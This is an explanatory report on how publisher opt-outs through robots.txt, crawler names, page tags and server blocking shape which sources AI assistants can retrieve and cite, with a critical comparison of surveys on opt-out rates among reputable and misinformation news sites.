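# How publisher opt-outs affect the sources AI assistants cite

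## How an assistant finds sources and how a publisher can refuse

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot answer many questions by searching the web before writing. Engineers call this grounding. The system gives the retrieved documents to a language model when it answers, so the answer rests on pages a reader can open as well as on what the model learned in training. According to *Explaining grounding* (Rijo, 2026), such an answer comes with the passages behind it, the queries that found them, and a record of which part of the answer each source supports. For any given question, a retrieval-grounded assistant can cite only the pages it can reach, which form its evidence base.

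Since OpenAI announced its crawler GPTBot in August 2023, many news organisations have refused AI companies some or all use of their pages. Any such refusal is an opt-out, whether the publisher posts a request in a public file or has its server block access. If newspapers that check their facts opt out while careless sites stay open, assistants may rely more on the careless sites and give worse answers.

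A publisher can refuse some AI uses of its articles and allow others, so an opt-out doesn't always affect what assistants cite. For example, a newspaper can keep its articles out of the training data for future models and still be cited by ChatGPT.

### One question, from query to citation

Suppose a user asks an assistant why eggs are so expensive again. Four web pages would help: a national newspaper's report, a bulletin from the agriculture ministry, a trade magazine's price survey, and an article from a site that mass-produces text to sell advertising. The newspaper can refuse the use of its report at three points: when a crawler comes to index it, when a program opens it live, and when the assistant's maker checks whether it may use a copy it already holds.

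A search engine searches its own stored index, so a search-index crawler must have visited the four sites and copied what it found before the user types anything. If the newspaper refuses that crawler, its report never enters the index. OpenAI says ChatGPT's search answers will not show a site that refuses its crawler, OAI-SearchBot, although the site can still appear as a navigational link. If a publisher changes its choice, OpenAI's systems take about a day to adjust.

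The assistant first rewrites the user's question as one or more concise search queries, such as "egg prices November 2026" and "avian flu laying hens", because conversational phrasing works poorly in search. Publishers cannot influence this step, though the wording of the queries determines which pages are considered.

The assistant then sends the queries to an index, which may belong to another company. Microsoft claims on its Bing blog that its grounding service "powers nearly every major AI assistant in the market". If so, a publisher that refuses only Microsoft could reduce the sources available to several rival products. Microsoft evidently expects publishers to care whether their pages are used in its own products or in other companies'. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that one of the settings Microsoft announced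 on 30 October 2026 lets its own products use a page while withholding it from the grounding service that it sells to others.

The assistant may open the live page for the most promising results, since the stored copy can be old or short. It does this through a user-triggered fetcher, a program that requests a page in response to a user's question. The newspaper can refuse a second time at this point. The assistant may still be able to cite the page after a refusal, because the index may hold its title and a few lines of text.

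Pages are ranked in the index, and often again once their full texts have been retrieved. Microsoft (2023) said that the first AI version of Bing centred its answers on high-ranking web content, and that the ranking gave heavy weight to relevance, quality and credibility, and freshness. When a newspaper is missing, a ranker that weighs credibility should place a ministry's bulletin above an advertising site, if the bulletin is available.

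Next, the assistant selects the passages it will give the model, which is the newspaper's third chance to refuse. Some controls leave a page in the index and restrict only what the company does with it. Microsoft's current controls are tags inside the page. The trade publication Search Engine Journal reports that a NOARCHIVE tag keeps the page out of Copilot's answers and grounding results, while NOCACHE limits Copilot to the page's address, title and snippet. With NOCACHE, the newspaper still gets its citation, but the model receives little more than the headline.

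Last, the model writes its answer from the selected passages and links to them. If none of them come from the newspaper, the user can't tell that it was dropped, because nothing in the answer shows that a source is missing.

### What robots.txt does

Most opt-outs take the form of a few lines in robots.txt, a plain text file at the root of a website. Site owners have used it since 1994, as Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao recount in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2026), their study of how news sites and misinformation sites treat AI crawlers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, turned the convention into a formal specification, RFC 9309, in 2022. An invented newspaper might publish this:

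```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/free/
```

Each block of lines is a group. Its User-agent lines name the crawlers it applies to. A user agent is the name a crawler gives when it requests a page, and an asterisk stands for every crawler that has no group of its own. Disallow and Allow take the beginning of a path, so a bare slash covers the whole site. Some files also include a crawl-delay, which is how long the publisher wants a crawler to wait between requests, and a sitemap, which links to a list of pages.

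A crawler with its own group follows that group and ignores the asterisk group, so a publisher must repeat any general rule it wants that crawler to follow. Within a group, the longest matching path wins, and Allow wins a tie. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) applied these rules to the files of several hundred startup companies. In the newspaper's sample file, GPTBot and ClaudeBot may fetch nothing. PerplexityBot has no group of its own, so it may fetch everything except the drafts. OAI-SearchBot may fetch only the free part of the archive, but it may read the drafts because the newspaper forgot to repeat that rule in its group. A publisher can easily grant or refuse more than it meant to, and a researcher reading the file can't tell whether the result was intended.

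A robots.txt file cannot physically block a crawler. The standard warns that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". A publisher that wants a barrier has to use active blocking, in which the server, or a protection service in front of it such as Cloudflare or Akamai, does not return the page. OpenAI tells advertisers whose pages its crawlers cannot reach that a crawler reads robots.txt and stops at once if the file disallows it, but that bot protection may still block a crawler the file permits. Checking robots.txt alone therefore misses some refusals.

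Active blocking fails if the server doesn't recognise the visitor. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the news sites in their study blocked visitors solely by the user agent they declared, and any program can declare a false one. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the network addresses their crawlers use, so that sites can check whether a visitor is genuine. Google has gone further for some of its programs with an experimental way to authenticate requests, which it documented in May 2026, according to its *Changelog*.

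The two methods can also interfere with each other. Under the standard, a crawler that receives a "forbidden" response when it requests robots.txt should assume that the site has no restrictions. Anthropic warns publishers that blocking its crawlers' network addresses may not guarantee a lasting opt-out, because the block also keeps the crawlers from reading robots.txt.

### Why one company runs several crawlers

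If OpenAI used one name for all its programs, a publisher could only allow or block them all. But the uses differ greatly in what they offer the publisher. Training uses the text but brings the publisher no readers. A search index can lead to a citation with a link. A live fetch happens while a person is waiting for that page or one like it. The large companies have therefore split their programs by purpose, and Anthropic says it did so to let publishers choose.

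OpenAI, Anthropic and Google document their own programs. The names below for Perplexity's and Microsoft's programs come from a list that Mehri and colleagues compiled from company documentation and a community registry.

| Company | Training | Search index | User-triggered fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User; robots.txt may not apply |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User; honours robots.txt |
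| Google | Google-Extended, a control name with no crawler behind it; also covers grounding in Gemini | Googlebot | Google-GeminiNotebook and Google-Agent |
| Perplexity | None listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User; generally ignores robots.txt |
| Microsoft | No separate name; page tags serve instead | Bingbot | None listed |

The companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to requests that users start. Anthropic promises that all three of its programs honour it. OpenAI says that the rules for automatic crawlers may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person starts each request. Perplexity takes the same position more firmly, according to Search Engine Journal. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI's statement on robots.txt covered ChatGPT-User until 9 December 2025, when the company removed the name. OpenAI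 has therefore not promised to comply if a newspaper disallows ChatGPT-User today. Even if it does comply, the newspaper can still appear in ChatGPT's search results, because OpenAI uses only OAI-SearchBot to decide which sites are eligible for those.

Google-Extended is a name that publishers can write in robots.txt to control how Google uses pages after Googlebot has crawled them. It covers both the training of future Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini apps and in Vertex AI, Google's service for developers. It doesn't affect whether or where a site appears in Google Search. It also leaves the site available to AI Overviews and AI Mode, the features of Google Search that answer a query with generated text, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining Google-Extended*. Those features are part of Search, which publishers control in robots.txt through the rules for Googlebot. A publisher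 that blocks Googlebot to stay out of AI Overviews also loses its ordinary search listing, which is why Google's separate control in Search Console, its dashboard for site owners, matters.

Google's user-triggered programs have narrower uses. Google-GeminiNotebook opens addresses that users of the Gemini Notebook research tool supply, and Google-Agent browses and carries out tasks at a user's request.

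Publishers cannot always tell from a crawler's name in their server logs how a company will use the content. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may crawl it once and use the result for both model training and search.

### Refusing training and refusing grounding

If a newspaper disallows only GPTBot and ClaudeBot, OpenAI and Anthropic will leave its pages out of the material they gather for training. Anthropic says the signal applies to the site's future material, so it doesn't cover articles already collected. Either assistant can still cite the newspaper, including stories published that morning, because OAI-SearchBot and Claude-SearchBot still index the site and the fetchers still open its pages. Some sites choose this arrangement on purpose. Of the 569 startup sites that Mehri and colleagues could read, 15 blocked a training crawler while leaving the search crawlers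 open, and none did the reverse.

If the newspaper also disallows the search crawlers, OpenAI says it will no longer appear in ChatGPT's search answers. Anthropic says that blocking Claude-SearchBot stops indexing and "may reduce" the site's visibility, while blocking Claude-User prevents Claude from retrieving the page in response to a user's query. These are the refusals that can change which sources an assistant cites, so a survey that treats a block on GPTBot the same as a block on OAI-SearchBot will overstate how much material assistants can no longer cite.

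Google is the exception because a single robots.txt name, Google-Extended, covers both training and grounded answers in the Gemini apps. A publisher that blocks it to opt out of training also withdraws from those answers, perhaps without meaning to.

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a shared signal that would replace the long list of company names with one group, addressed to `__usage_ai-training`. No crawler has that name, so the group states a preference about use without blocking any visits. Anthropic says it has begun to recognise the signal and is extending it across its services, though a rule that names ClaudeBot still takes priority. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google aims for early 2027, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. OpenAI commits only to "the coming months" and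 is keeping its existing crawler controls in force, according to its *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*.

Rijo reports that Google will also apply the signal to Gemini grounding. The same two lines will therefore remove a newspaper's citations from Gemini but not from ChatGPT. Anyone comparing the two assistants after early 2027 will have to account for this difference.

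Publishers have no equally simple signal for the uses that determine citations. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the IETF working group on AI preferences has nearly settled a definition of "AI training" and provisionally agreed on one for "search", but is still debating the category that would include grounding. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic wrote the shared signal as an individual draft with no formal standing, and he included no counterpart for search. Cooper considers that a missed opportunity because the two companies that run almost all of the web search market had signed up.

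Microsoft is acting independently and will honour separate preferences for training and grounding from February 2027. A publisher will be able to refuse training while still allowing Copilot to cite its articles. Sites that rely on the old NOARCHIVE and NOCACHE tags will lose their restrictions unless they set the new preferences by 1 March 2027. Copilot may start using some pages as sources again that spring because their publishers did not update their settings. Cloudflare already offers its customers a robots.txt line called Content-Signal, with separate entries for search, AI input and training. Like the shared signal, it states a preference about how a page is used after a crawler has it.

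### The four links

The claim that opt-outs make assistants less reliable is really four claims in a row.

1. Reputable sites opt out more often than unreliable ones.
2. The opt-outs work, in the sense that the pages stay out of answers.
3. Assistants cite worse sources in their place.
4. The answers become less accurate.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallow at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. They based both labels on ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, counting sites as reputable if they rated high on factual reporting and credibility, and as misinformation if they rated low on both. But their list of 63 AI user agents includes both training crawlers and retrieval programs. If the gap came only from sites refusing training crawlers, it would not change which sources assistants cite.

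A newspaper's robots.txt file won't keep its text from an assistant if a crawler ignores the file, if the assistant's company exempts its user-triggered fetcher, or if the text also appears on another site that doesn't block crawlers. The differences between Claude-User and Perplexity-User suggest that the same opt-out can work for one assistant but not another.

The third depends on who else has written about the subject. Ministries, trade magazines and a dozen other newspapers report egg prices, so losing one report may make no difference. The danger is a data void, a question on which so few reliable pages exist or can be reached that poor ones dominate the results. A typical case would be a scandal that only one local newspaper has investigated, since its refusal could remove the only reliable source.

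As for the fourth, a low-quality site can still be right about a simple fact, such as the price of eggs. A model can also detect that a source is weak and hedge its answer or decline to give one.

Because the rates at each step multiply, a large effect at the start can become a small one at the end. In an invented example, the best page for 400 out of 1,000 questions belongs to a publisher that opts out. The opt-out keeps that page from the assistant in 200 of those cases, and the assistant uses another sound page in 150 of them and a poor page in 50. If one in five poor pages has the fact wrong, the opt-outs spoil 10 answers in 1,000. If the same 200 questions fell in data voids, where a poor page always fills the gap, the opt-outs would spoil 40. Counting robots.txt files would not reveal this difference, because the same publishers opt out in both cases.

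It is also unsafe to infer from a bad answer that publisher opt-outs caused it. An assistant may cite a spam site about eggs because every newspaper has blocked the assistant, or it could just as easily have had access to six newspapers and ranked the spam site above them. The only way to tell which happened is to compare answers to the same question with and without the refusing publishers' pages.

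## Counting which publishers opt out

The first of the four links, that reputable sites opt out more often than unreliable ones, is the easiest to check because anyone can download a site's robots.txt file. Published opt-out rates for news sites still range from 7% in Brazil to 79% among the biggest British and American sites. Some of that variation reflects real differences in how often sites opt out, and the rest comes from how people count.

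### From a text file to a percentage

Researchers calculate an opt-out rate by picking a list of sites, downloading their robots.txt files, checking which crawlers each file disallows, and dividing the number of sites that opt out by the number checked. Small choices in these steps can halve or double the rate.

AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covers the 10,000 most popular sites in Tranco, a public ranking of websites. On 25 November 2026, AnswerIndex reported that 25.2% of sites blocked GPTBot and 16.2% blocked OAI-SearchBot. Four days later it cut those figures to 16.8% and 6.7%, using the same data. The difference came from 715 sites whose servers had refused requests for robots.txt. AnswerIndex had counted them as blocking every crawler, but under the robots.txt standard such a refusal means no restrictions. It now leaves them out and divides by the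 6,368 sites whose files it could read. Dividing by all 10,000 would lower the GPTBot figure to about 10.7%.

It's hard to say how to count those 715 sites. A server that blocks a request for robots.txt may also block requests for articles, in which case assistants can't reach the site. Or it may block only unfamiliar programs like AnswerIndex's and let OpenAI's crawlers in.

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, publishes a running count of opt-outs among 504 publishers, *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. Some of these publishers block IPTC's own crawler. IPTC keeps them in the count because publishers that block an unfamiliar crawler are the most likely to block AI companies, and leaving them out would lower the opt-out rate.

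A second mistake is to count every file that names a crawler as a block, since some files name a crawler to allow it. Among the startup sites that Mehri and colleagues read, 98 files named GPTBot but only 11 sites blocked it. Counting names would have overstated blocking about ninefold. News publishers rarely name an AI crawler to allow it, so the error would be small for them.

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that roughly 75% of the publishers in its sample blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. A cumulative count like this doesn't fall when publishers sign a licence and lift their blocks, so it shouldn't be compared directly with a count made on a single day.

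### Reputable sites against misinformation sites

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues made the fullest comparison. They labelled sites as reputable or misinformation using Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) ratings for accuracy and credibility. The 3,369 reputable sites also had to be at or near the political centre, or in MBFC's pro-science category. The 710 misinformation sites were those MBFC had classed as questionable or as conspiracy and pseudoscience.

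The researchers then merged four catalogues into their list of 63 AI user agents and fetched the robots.txt files from servers in seven parts of the world. Of the reputable sites, 3,299 were still running and 3,179 had a valid file. Of the misinformation sites, 672 were running and 493 had a valid file. A site with a file counted as refusing if the file barred at least one agent from the entire site, which gave the 60.0% for reputable sites and the 9.1% for misinformation sites.

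Those percentages leave out sites with no robots.txt file, even though such sites are open to all crawlers and misinformation sites lack the file far more often. As shares of all running sites, the figures are about 58% and 7%, so the published comparison slightly understates the gap in stated policy.

Reputable sites refused an average of 15.5 agents and misinformation sites 0.77, but the 15.5 may be unreliable. It implies an average of about 26 among reputable sites that refuse any, which would fit a chart in the paper where the median passes 25 by early 2025. But the researchers also write that only about a quarter of reputable sites refuse more than ten agents, in which case the median can't be above ten, even among the sites that refuse at least one. At least one of these figures must be wrong. The 60.0% and 9.1% don't depend on them.

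Archived robots.txt files show that the gap between reputable and misinformation sites widened over time. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of reputable sites disallowed at least one AI agent. That share rose to 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Among misinformation sites, it rose from 4.6% to 9.2% over the whole period.

Misinformation sites make up 13% of the sites with a readable file in this study. Because of this gap, they would make up 26% of the remaining sites if an assistant could not reach any site that refuses at least one AI agent. That is a worst case, since some of those refusals cover only training. The 13% also depends on how many misinformation sites MBFC has rated, which may have little to do with how often an assistant would come across one.

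### Who decides what counts as reputable

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, ran a similar count on 3,668 outlets in September 2025 and got a similar result. Of the outlets with high factual reporting, 55.4% blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those with low factual reporting. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also reported results for outlets with a mixed record, which Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues had left out. Only 8.4% of these blocked GPTBot, close to the rate for outlets with low factual reporting. An assistant that lost its high-quality sources would therefore still have access to many mediocre ones, as well as outright misinformation.

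Both teams relied on MBFC's ratings, so the second count can't be used to check those ratings for bias. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 58.0% of outlets MBFC labels politically neutral blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning outlets. The larger comparison's reputable list includes only sites near the political centre, so its gap between accurate and inaccurate sites could partly reflect a difference between centrist and partisan sites.

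NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites from 0 to 100 for reliability, checked the 500 news sites with the most engagement in 2024. In *AI Chatbots Are Blocked by 67% of Top News Sites*, Brewster, Fishman and Glick (2024) reported that 67% of sites scoring above 80 refused at least one of seven AI crawlers, compared with 37% of sites scoring 60 to 80 and 9% of sites scoring below 60.

The 9% figure is fragile because it represents only two of the 23 sites in the low group. One of them was MSNBC.com, which scored 49.5 and blocked all seven crawlers. Many readers would be surprised to find MSNBC in the same class as ZeroHedge, a finance blog that NewsGuard scored at 15 for promoting debunked conspiracy theories. Removing MSNBC would sharpen the contrast, but its inclusion shows how much the result can depend on where a rater draws the line. NewsGuard also discloses a commercial interest,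 since it licenses its ratings to AI companies that want to improve their answers.

Brewster and colleagues read robots.txt files, so they didn't measure whether chatbots are "relying instead on low-quality sources", as the rest of the NewsGuard headline has it. They acknowledge that nobody outside the companies can tell which sources shape the answers. In the same worst case as before, where every refusal closes a site completely, low-quality sites would go from about 5% of the 500 to about 11% of the sites left. Their share roughly doubles in both samples, but it remains low among popular sites.

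### Popularity and other explanations

Popular sites have more staff and more to protect, so they may block AI crawlers regardless of how good their reporting is. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 25.2% of the thousand most visited websites blocked GPTBot, compared with 10.6% of the top million. If reputable news sites are also more popular, popularity could explain some of the gap.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues examined this by comparing the Tranco ranks of the sites that refused an AI agent, 1,908 reputable and 45 misinformation. The two groups looked alike down to about rank 10,000 and then diverged, and the researchers concluded that popularity alone doesn't determine what a site does. This test is weak because it includes only sites that refuse, so it can't show whether reputable and misinformation sites of the same rank refuse at different rates.

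Fourteen of the misinformation sites in the top 10,000 were reachable, and a manual reading of their files found that four refused at least one AI agent. That is 29%, about three times the rate for misinformation sites in general. The sample is small, but more popular misinformation sites do seem more likely to refuse AI agents.

Site popularity is unlikely to explain the whole gap in opt-outs between sites with high and low factual reporting. The share of sites that block GPTBot is about 2.4 times as high among the top thousand sites as among the top million, but 15 times as high among sites with high factual reporting as among those with low.

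The type of business probably accounts for some of the rest, since few conspiracy sites grew out of newspapers with circulation departments and lawyers. Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers?* found that 57% of leading print publications blocked OpenAI at the end of 2023, compared with 48% of broadcasters and 31% of outlets that started online.

The sites in a survey of thousands are also less independent than the sample size suggests, because one parent company's decision can change dozens of entries. Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, lists the publishers that now refuse all robots by default. Many of them belong to News Corp, including *The Times* and *The Sun* in Britain, *The Australian* and the *Herald Sun*.

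These confounders are a serious problem for explaining why publishers refuse, but they matter much less for judging what assistants can cite. A newspaper's absence from the index limits what assistants can cite, whether the cause is the newspaper's size or its ownership by News Corp.

### Which refusals affect citations

A rate for "at least one AI crawler" combines refusals of training with refusals that affect citations. The archived files that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues collected show the two separately. Refusals of GPTBot, which collects training data, by reputable sites reached 53% in May 2024 and then stopped rising, so publishers had largely decided about training by then. Refusals of the fetcher ChatGPT-User kept rising, from 1% in September 2023 to 35% in May 2024 and 45% in May 2025.

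PerplexityBot, a search-index crawler, shows the same pattern over a shorter period. Press reports in June 2024 accused Perplexity of ignoring robots.txt. The next month, 26 reputable sites that had given PerplexityBot partial access disallowed it entirely, and the share of reputable sites disallowing it rose from 18% in September to 39% in January 2025. No more than 2.6% of misinformation sites disallowed ChatGPT-User in May 2025. The difference between reputable and misinformation sites' robots.txt files therefore reflects more than their attitudes to AI training.

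Three other counts break the figures down by crawler. *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, by the marketing firm BuzzStream, covers the top 50 news sites by traffic in each of Britain and the United States. IPTC's count comes from its *Metawatch* project, which spans 122 countries and last ran on 1 November 2026. *State of Web Access 2026*, by Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping tools, includes 100 publishing sites. The table gives the percentage of sites that refuse each crawler name in robots.txt, with the reputable sites from the MBFC comparison in the first column of figures.

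| User agent | Used for | Reputable news sites, May 2025 | Top UK and US news sites, 2025 | 504 publishers worldwide, November 2026 | 100 publishing sites, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Training | 52.5 | 62 | 38.1 | 41 |
| CCBot (Common Crawl, a public web archive) | Training | 48.3 | 75 | 41.3 | 40 |
| ClaudeBot | Training | 42.2 | 69 | 37.5 | 34 |
| Google-Extended | Training and Gemini grounding | 43.7 | 46 | 29.9 | 31 |
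| PerplexityBot | Search index | 38.7 (January) | 67 | 29.7 | 31 |
| OAI-SearchBot | Search index | Not reported | 49 | 20.0 | 18 |
| Claude-SearchBot | Search index | Not reported | Not tested | 19.3 | Not reported |
| ChatGPT-User | User-triggered fetching | 45.3 | 40 | 24.8 | 29 |

The OAI-SearchBot row matters most, because only that name determines whether a site can appear in ChatGPT's search results. About half of the biggest British and American news sites disallowed it in 2025. In the two broader samples from 2026, about one publisher in five does. The high rates for ChatGPT-User matter less than they used to, because OpenAI no longer promises that ChatGPT-User will follow robots.txt.

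Only 1.2% of the publishers in IPTC's count refuse Bingbot. If Microsoft's grounding service does supply nearly every major assistant, those assistants can still reach almost all of these publishers through it, including most of those that refuse OpenAI and Anthropic by name. Some publishers may restrict Microsoft with tags inside their pages, which a robots.txt count misses.

BuzzStream reports that 71% of top news sites block a retrieval crawler. That figure depends on counting Claude-Web, which 66% of the sites block. Claude-Web is not among Anthropic's three current crawlers, and BuzzStream tested neither Claude-SearchBot nor Claude-User. Many publishers seem to have copied an old list of names, and blocking a retired crawler doesn't keep their content out of Claude's answers. Publishers can also be slow to add a new crawler to their lists, which leaves it unblocked.

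Atalaya AI's *We checked 751 popular sites in Mexico, the US and Canada* (2026) found that 59% of the Mexican sites that block a training crawler also block at least one AI search crawler. The figure was 64% in the American sample, which mixes commercial, government and university sites, and 47% in Canada. These shares are close enough to half that a block on training is a poor guide to a block on search.

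Fox News began blocking eight training crawlers, but no search crawlers, between 19 and 25 November 2026, according to AnswerIndex. BuzzStream's 2025 list had shown it blocking nothing. Any survey of "AI blocking" will now count Fox News as a blocker, although ChatGPT can cite it exactly as before.

Because some publishers license their content to one AI company and not others, the number of opt-outs depends on which company's crawlers are checked. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers admitted OpenAI's crawlers but refused those of its rivals. A survey that checks only GPTBot would record these newspapers as open, even though they are closed to Claude and Perplexity.

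Publishers can also use Cloudflare's Content-Signal line to say directly whether they allow grounding. According to IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal*, 21 of 502 publishers have one. The Norwegian newspaper Dagbladet allows search but refuses both AI answers and training. Others, such as CamboJA News in Cambodia, allow search, refuse training and leave the entry for AI answers blank.

### Refusals that a list of names misses

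A publisher can block all robots by default and list the exceptions. Dow Jones switched to this approach in May 2026, Deck reports, and the *Wall Street Journal* now allows more than 60 robots, including three from OpenAI, which has a licence with the *Journal*'s parent company. A survey that searches the file for "PerplexityBot" would find no rule against it and could record the *Journal* as open to Perplexity. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers block all robots by default, according to a count Deck cites from the crawler-tracking company Known Agents. Reuters, *Time* and *The Atlantic* have also adopted lists of approved robots, so this error will become more common if surveys keep searching only for robots' names.

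Including these general refusals can cause the opposite error. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* gets its headline figure by adding the 12.7% of sites that name an AI crawler to the 27.2% that block all robots. The second number is hard to believe. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 4.0% of the top million sites refuse Googlebot, and it would be odd if so many sites blocked every robot except Google's. Zyte's table for publishers lists 87% of them as disallowing the asterisk group, which only makes sense if it includes sites that block a single folder, such as one for drafts, and haven't opted out of AI. The article also reports that 64% of newspapers refuse at least one AI crawler by name, which is in line with other surveys.

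Known Agents' *Publisher Robots.txt Leaderboard* measures the share of AI scrapers known to the company that each publisher disallows. The average is 21%. A newspaper could disallow every crawler from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity and still score badly, because Known Agents also tracks obscure crawlers. The company sells tools to publishers who want a better score.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also tested for active blocking, which robots.txt doesn't show. They requested each site's homepage with an ordinary research user agent, then as ClaudeBot and as Anthropic-AI, an older Anthropic name. They then repeated the request with the research user agent to exclude sites whose responses had changed for other reasons. They counted a site as blocking if it answered the research user agent but refused the AI one.

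Reputable sites blocked ClaudeBot about as often as misinformation sites did (24.8% and 25.6%). They blocked Anthropic-AI more often than misinformation sites did (18.0% and 10.2%).

This weakens the 60-to-9 comparison considerably. In robots.txt, 42% of reputable sites and 3% of misinformation sites refused ClaudeBot, a ratio of about 14 to 1. Counting sites that refuse it by either method gives between 42% and 67% of reputable sites and between 26% and 29% of misinformation sites, depending on how many sites use both. The ratio falls to between 1.5 and 2.6, although these estimates are rough because the samples differ slightly.

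The misinformation sites probably didn't decide to keep Anthropic out. Of the 56 that blocked both names at the server, only one had matching rules in robots.txt, compared with 230 of the 486 reputable sites that blocked both names at the server. Most likely, a hosting company or security service blocks ClaudeBot for its customers by default, though an assistant can't get the page whether or not the site chose the block.

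This test supports only limited conclusions. It covered two crawler names, neither of which belongs to a program that finds pages for answers, so it doesn't show whether misinformation sites also block OAI-SearchBot or PerplexityBot. The researchers sent the requests from their own address, and some security services may block a fake ClaudeBot but admit the real one. The comparison also excluded sites that refused even the ordinary research request, which removed the sites with the strictest defences.

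Some publishers have since moved well beyond robots.txt. People Inc., a large American magazine publisher, began blocking robots by default at the start of 2026, and Deck reports that the number it blocks rose from 2,000 to more than 30,000. A count of active blocking made today might well differ from the one above, though it is unclear whether the figure for misinformation sites would be higher or lower.

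### Large sites, small sites and other countries

None of these surveys weights sites by traffic. A national newspaper and a small-town weekly each count once, though an assistant would probably cite the national paper far more often. Several surveys address this by including only popular sites, which is why BuzzStream's rates are so much higher than IPTC's.

The first 25 entries on BuzzStream's list of popular sites need careful reading because they include the BBC twice, Yahoo twice, Google News, which mostly links to other publishers' articles, and Mumsnet, a forum for parents. BuzzStream marks 21 of the 25 as blocking training, but only nine as fully blocking retrieval and another ten as blocking some retrieval crawlers. *The Guardian*, third on the list, blocks only training. So in 2025, at least some assistants could still access a good deal of reporting from the sites with the largest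 audiences.

Ideally, a count of opt-outs would weight each site by how often assistants would cite it if they could. Human traffic only approximates this, because a specialist site with few readers may be the best source on its subject.

Blocking rates vary more by country than by most of the factors discussed so far. At the end of 2023, the Reuters Institute checked the 15 most widely used news sites in each of ten countries. Overall, 48% blocked OpenAI and 24% blocked Google's AI products, but the OpenAI figure was 79% in the United States and 20% in both Mexico and Poland. The institute counted a site as blocking OpenAI if it refused GPTBot, ChatGPT-User or all robots, so the OpenAI figures combine blocks on training with blocks on fetching.

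The share is lower still in Brazil, where Commbox's *The Protocol Gap* found that 7.2% of news sites refused at least one AI crawler in November 2025. A 2026 South African edition covers 263 news sites and was produced, according to Davis (2026), by the Journalism Relay Project and two partner organisations. Daily Maverick's *SA news sites block AI scrapers at half the rate* reports that the South African share was 30.4% in May 2026, up 0.7 points since December.

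The Daily Maverick's headline makes an uneven comparison between South Africa and the top publishers in richer countries. The South African list includes small outlets, which rarely block anything, while the Reuters Institute's figures for richer countries cover only the leading sites and were more than two years old.

MBFC mainly rates English-language sites, so the 60% figure applies to the English-speaking press. In a country where 7% of news sites refuse any AI crawler, opt-outs can't change the mix of good and bad sources by much, even if all of those sites are reputable. Opt-outs should therefore affect the sources cited for a question in Portuguese about Brazilian politics less than those cited for a question in English about American politics.

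The English-language trend is less certain after 2025. The comparison of reputable and misinformation sites ends in May of that year, and the closest later figure is the 55.4% for GPTBot that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found in September. IPTC's figure for November 2026, 49.1% of publishers refusing at least one agent, comes from a far more international sample, so it doesn't show that refusals have fallen. AnswerIndex checked sites six days apart in November and found that only 27 of the 6,317 with a readable file on both dates had changed their treatment of any crawler.

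### Journals, universities and governments

If newspapers opt out, an assistant might cite journals or official sites instead, which in many cases would be better sources. It can only do so if those sites haven't opted out too.

Most leading journals apparently block AI bots. MediaPost's *Swatting The Bots* cites figures from ImmuniWeb, a security company, that put the share at 74% for top academic journals, 73% for research databases, and 83% for newspapers and magazines. ImmuniWeb's *The Current State of Data Scraping on the Web* explains that the company used its own website security test, which checks whether a site has adequate protection against scraping. This test covers more than whether a site has opted out of AI, and the 83% for newspapers is well above what Zyte found by reading robots.txt. The rates for journals may be inflated too.

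Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, among the top million websites, 9.0% of education and science sites refused GPTBot, compared with more than 14% of news and politics sites and 4.0% of shopping sites. Universities' public pages are mostly open to AI crawlers, even when the journals their staff publish in refuse them.

The evidence on governments is thin. Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software, found that 42% of law and government sites blocked AI bots in a count that runs to the end of 2024. At that rate, it is quite possible that the ministry's bulletin in the egg example would be missing along with the newspaper's report. But the count includes blocks on all robots, and it groups law firms with governments. In ImmuniWeb's test, 64% of leading American law firms blocked AI bots, so law firms could account for much of the 42%.

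Two cases in AnswerIndex's data show how unsettled the counts are. Between 19 and 25 November 2026, the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, stopped serving its robots.txt file to AnswerIndex's crawler and so dropped out of the blocking statistics. UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, now admits all 14 AI agents that AnswerIndex checks. None of these surveys gives a separate rate for public health agencies, the sources an assistant would most need for a medical question if the journals were closed to it.

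## Checking whether an opt-out keeps a page out of answers

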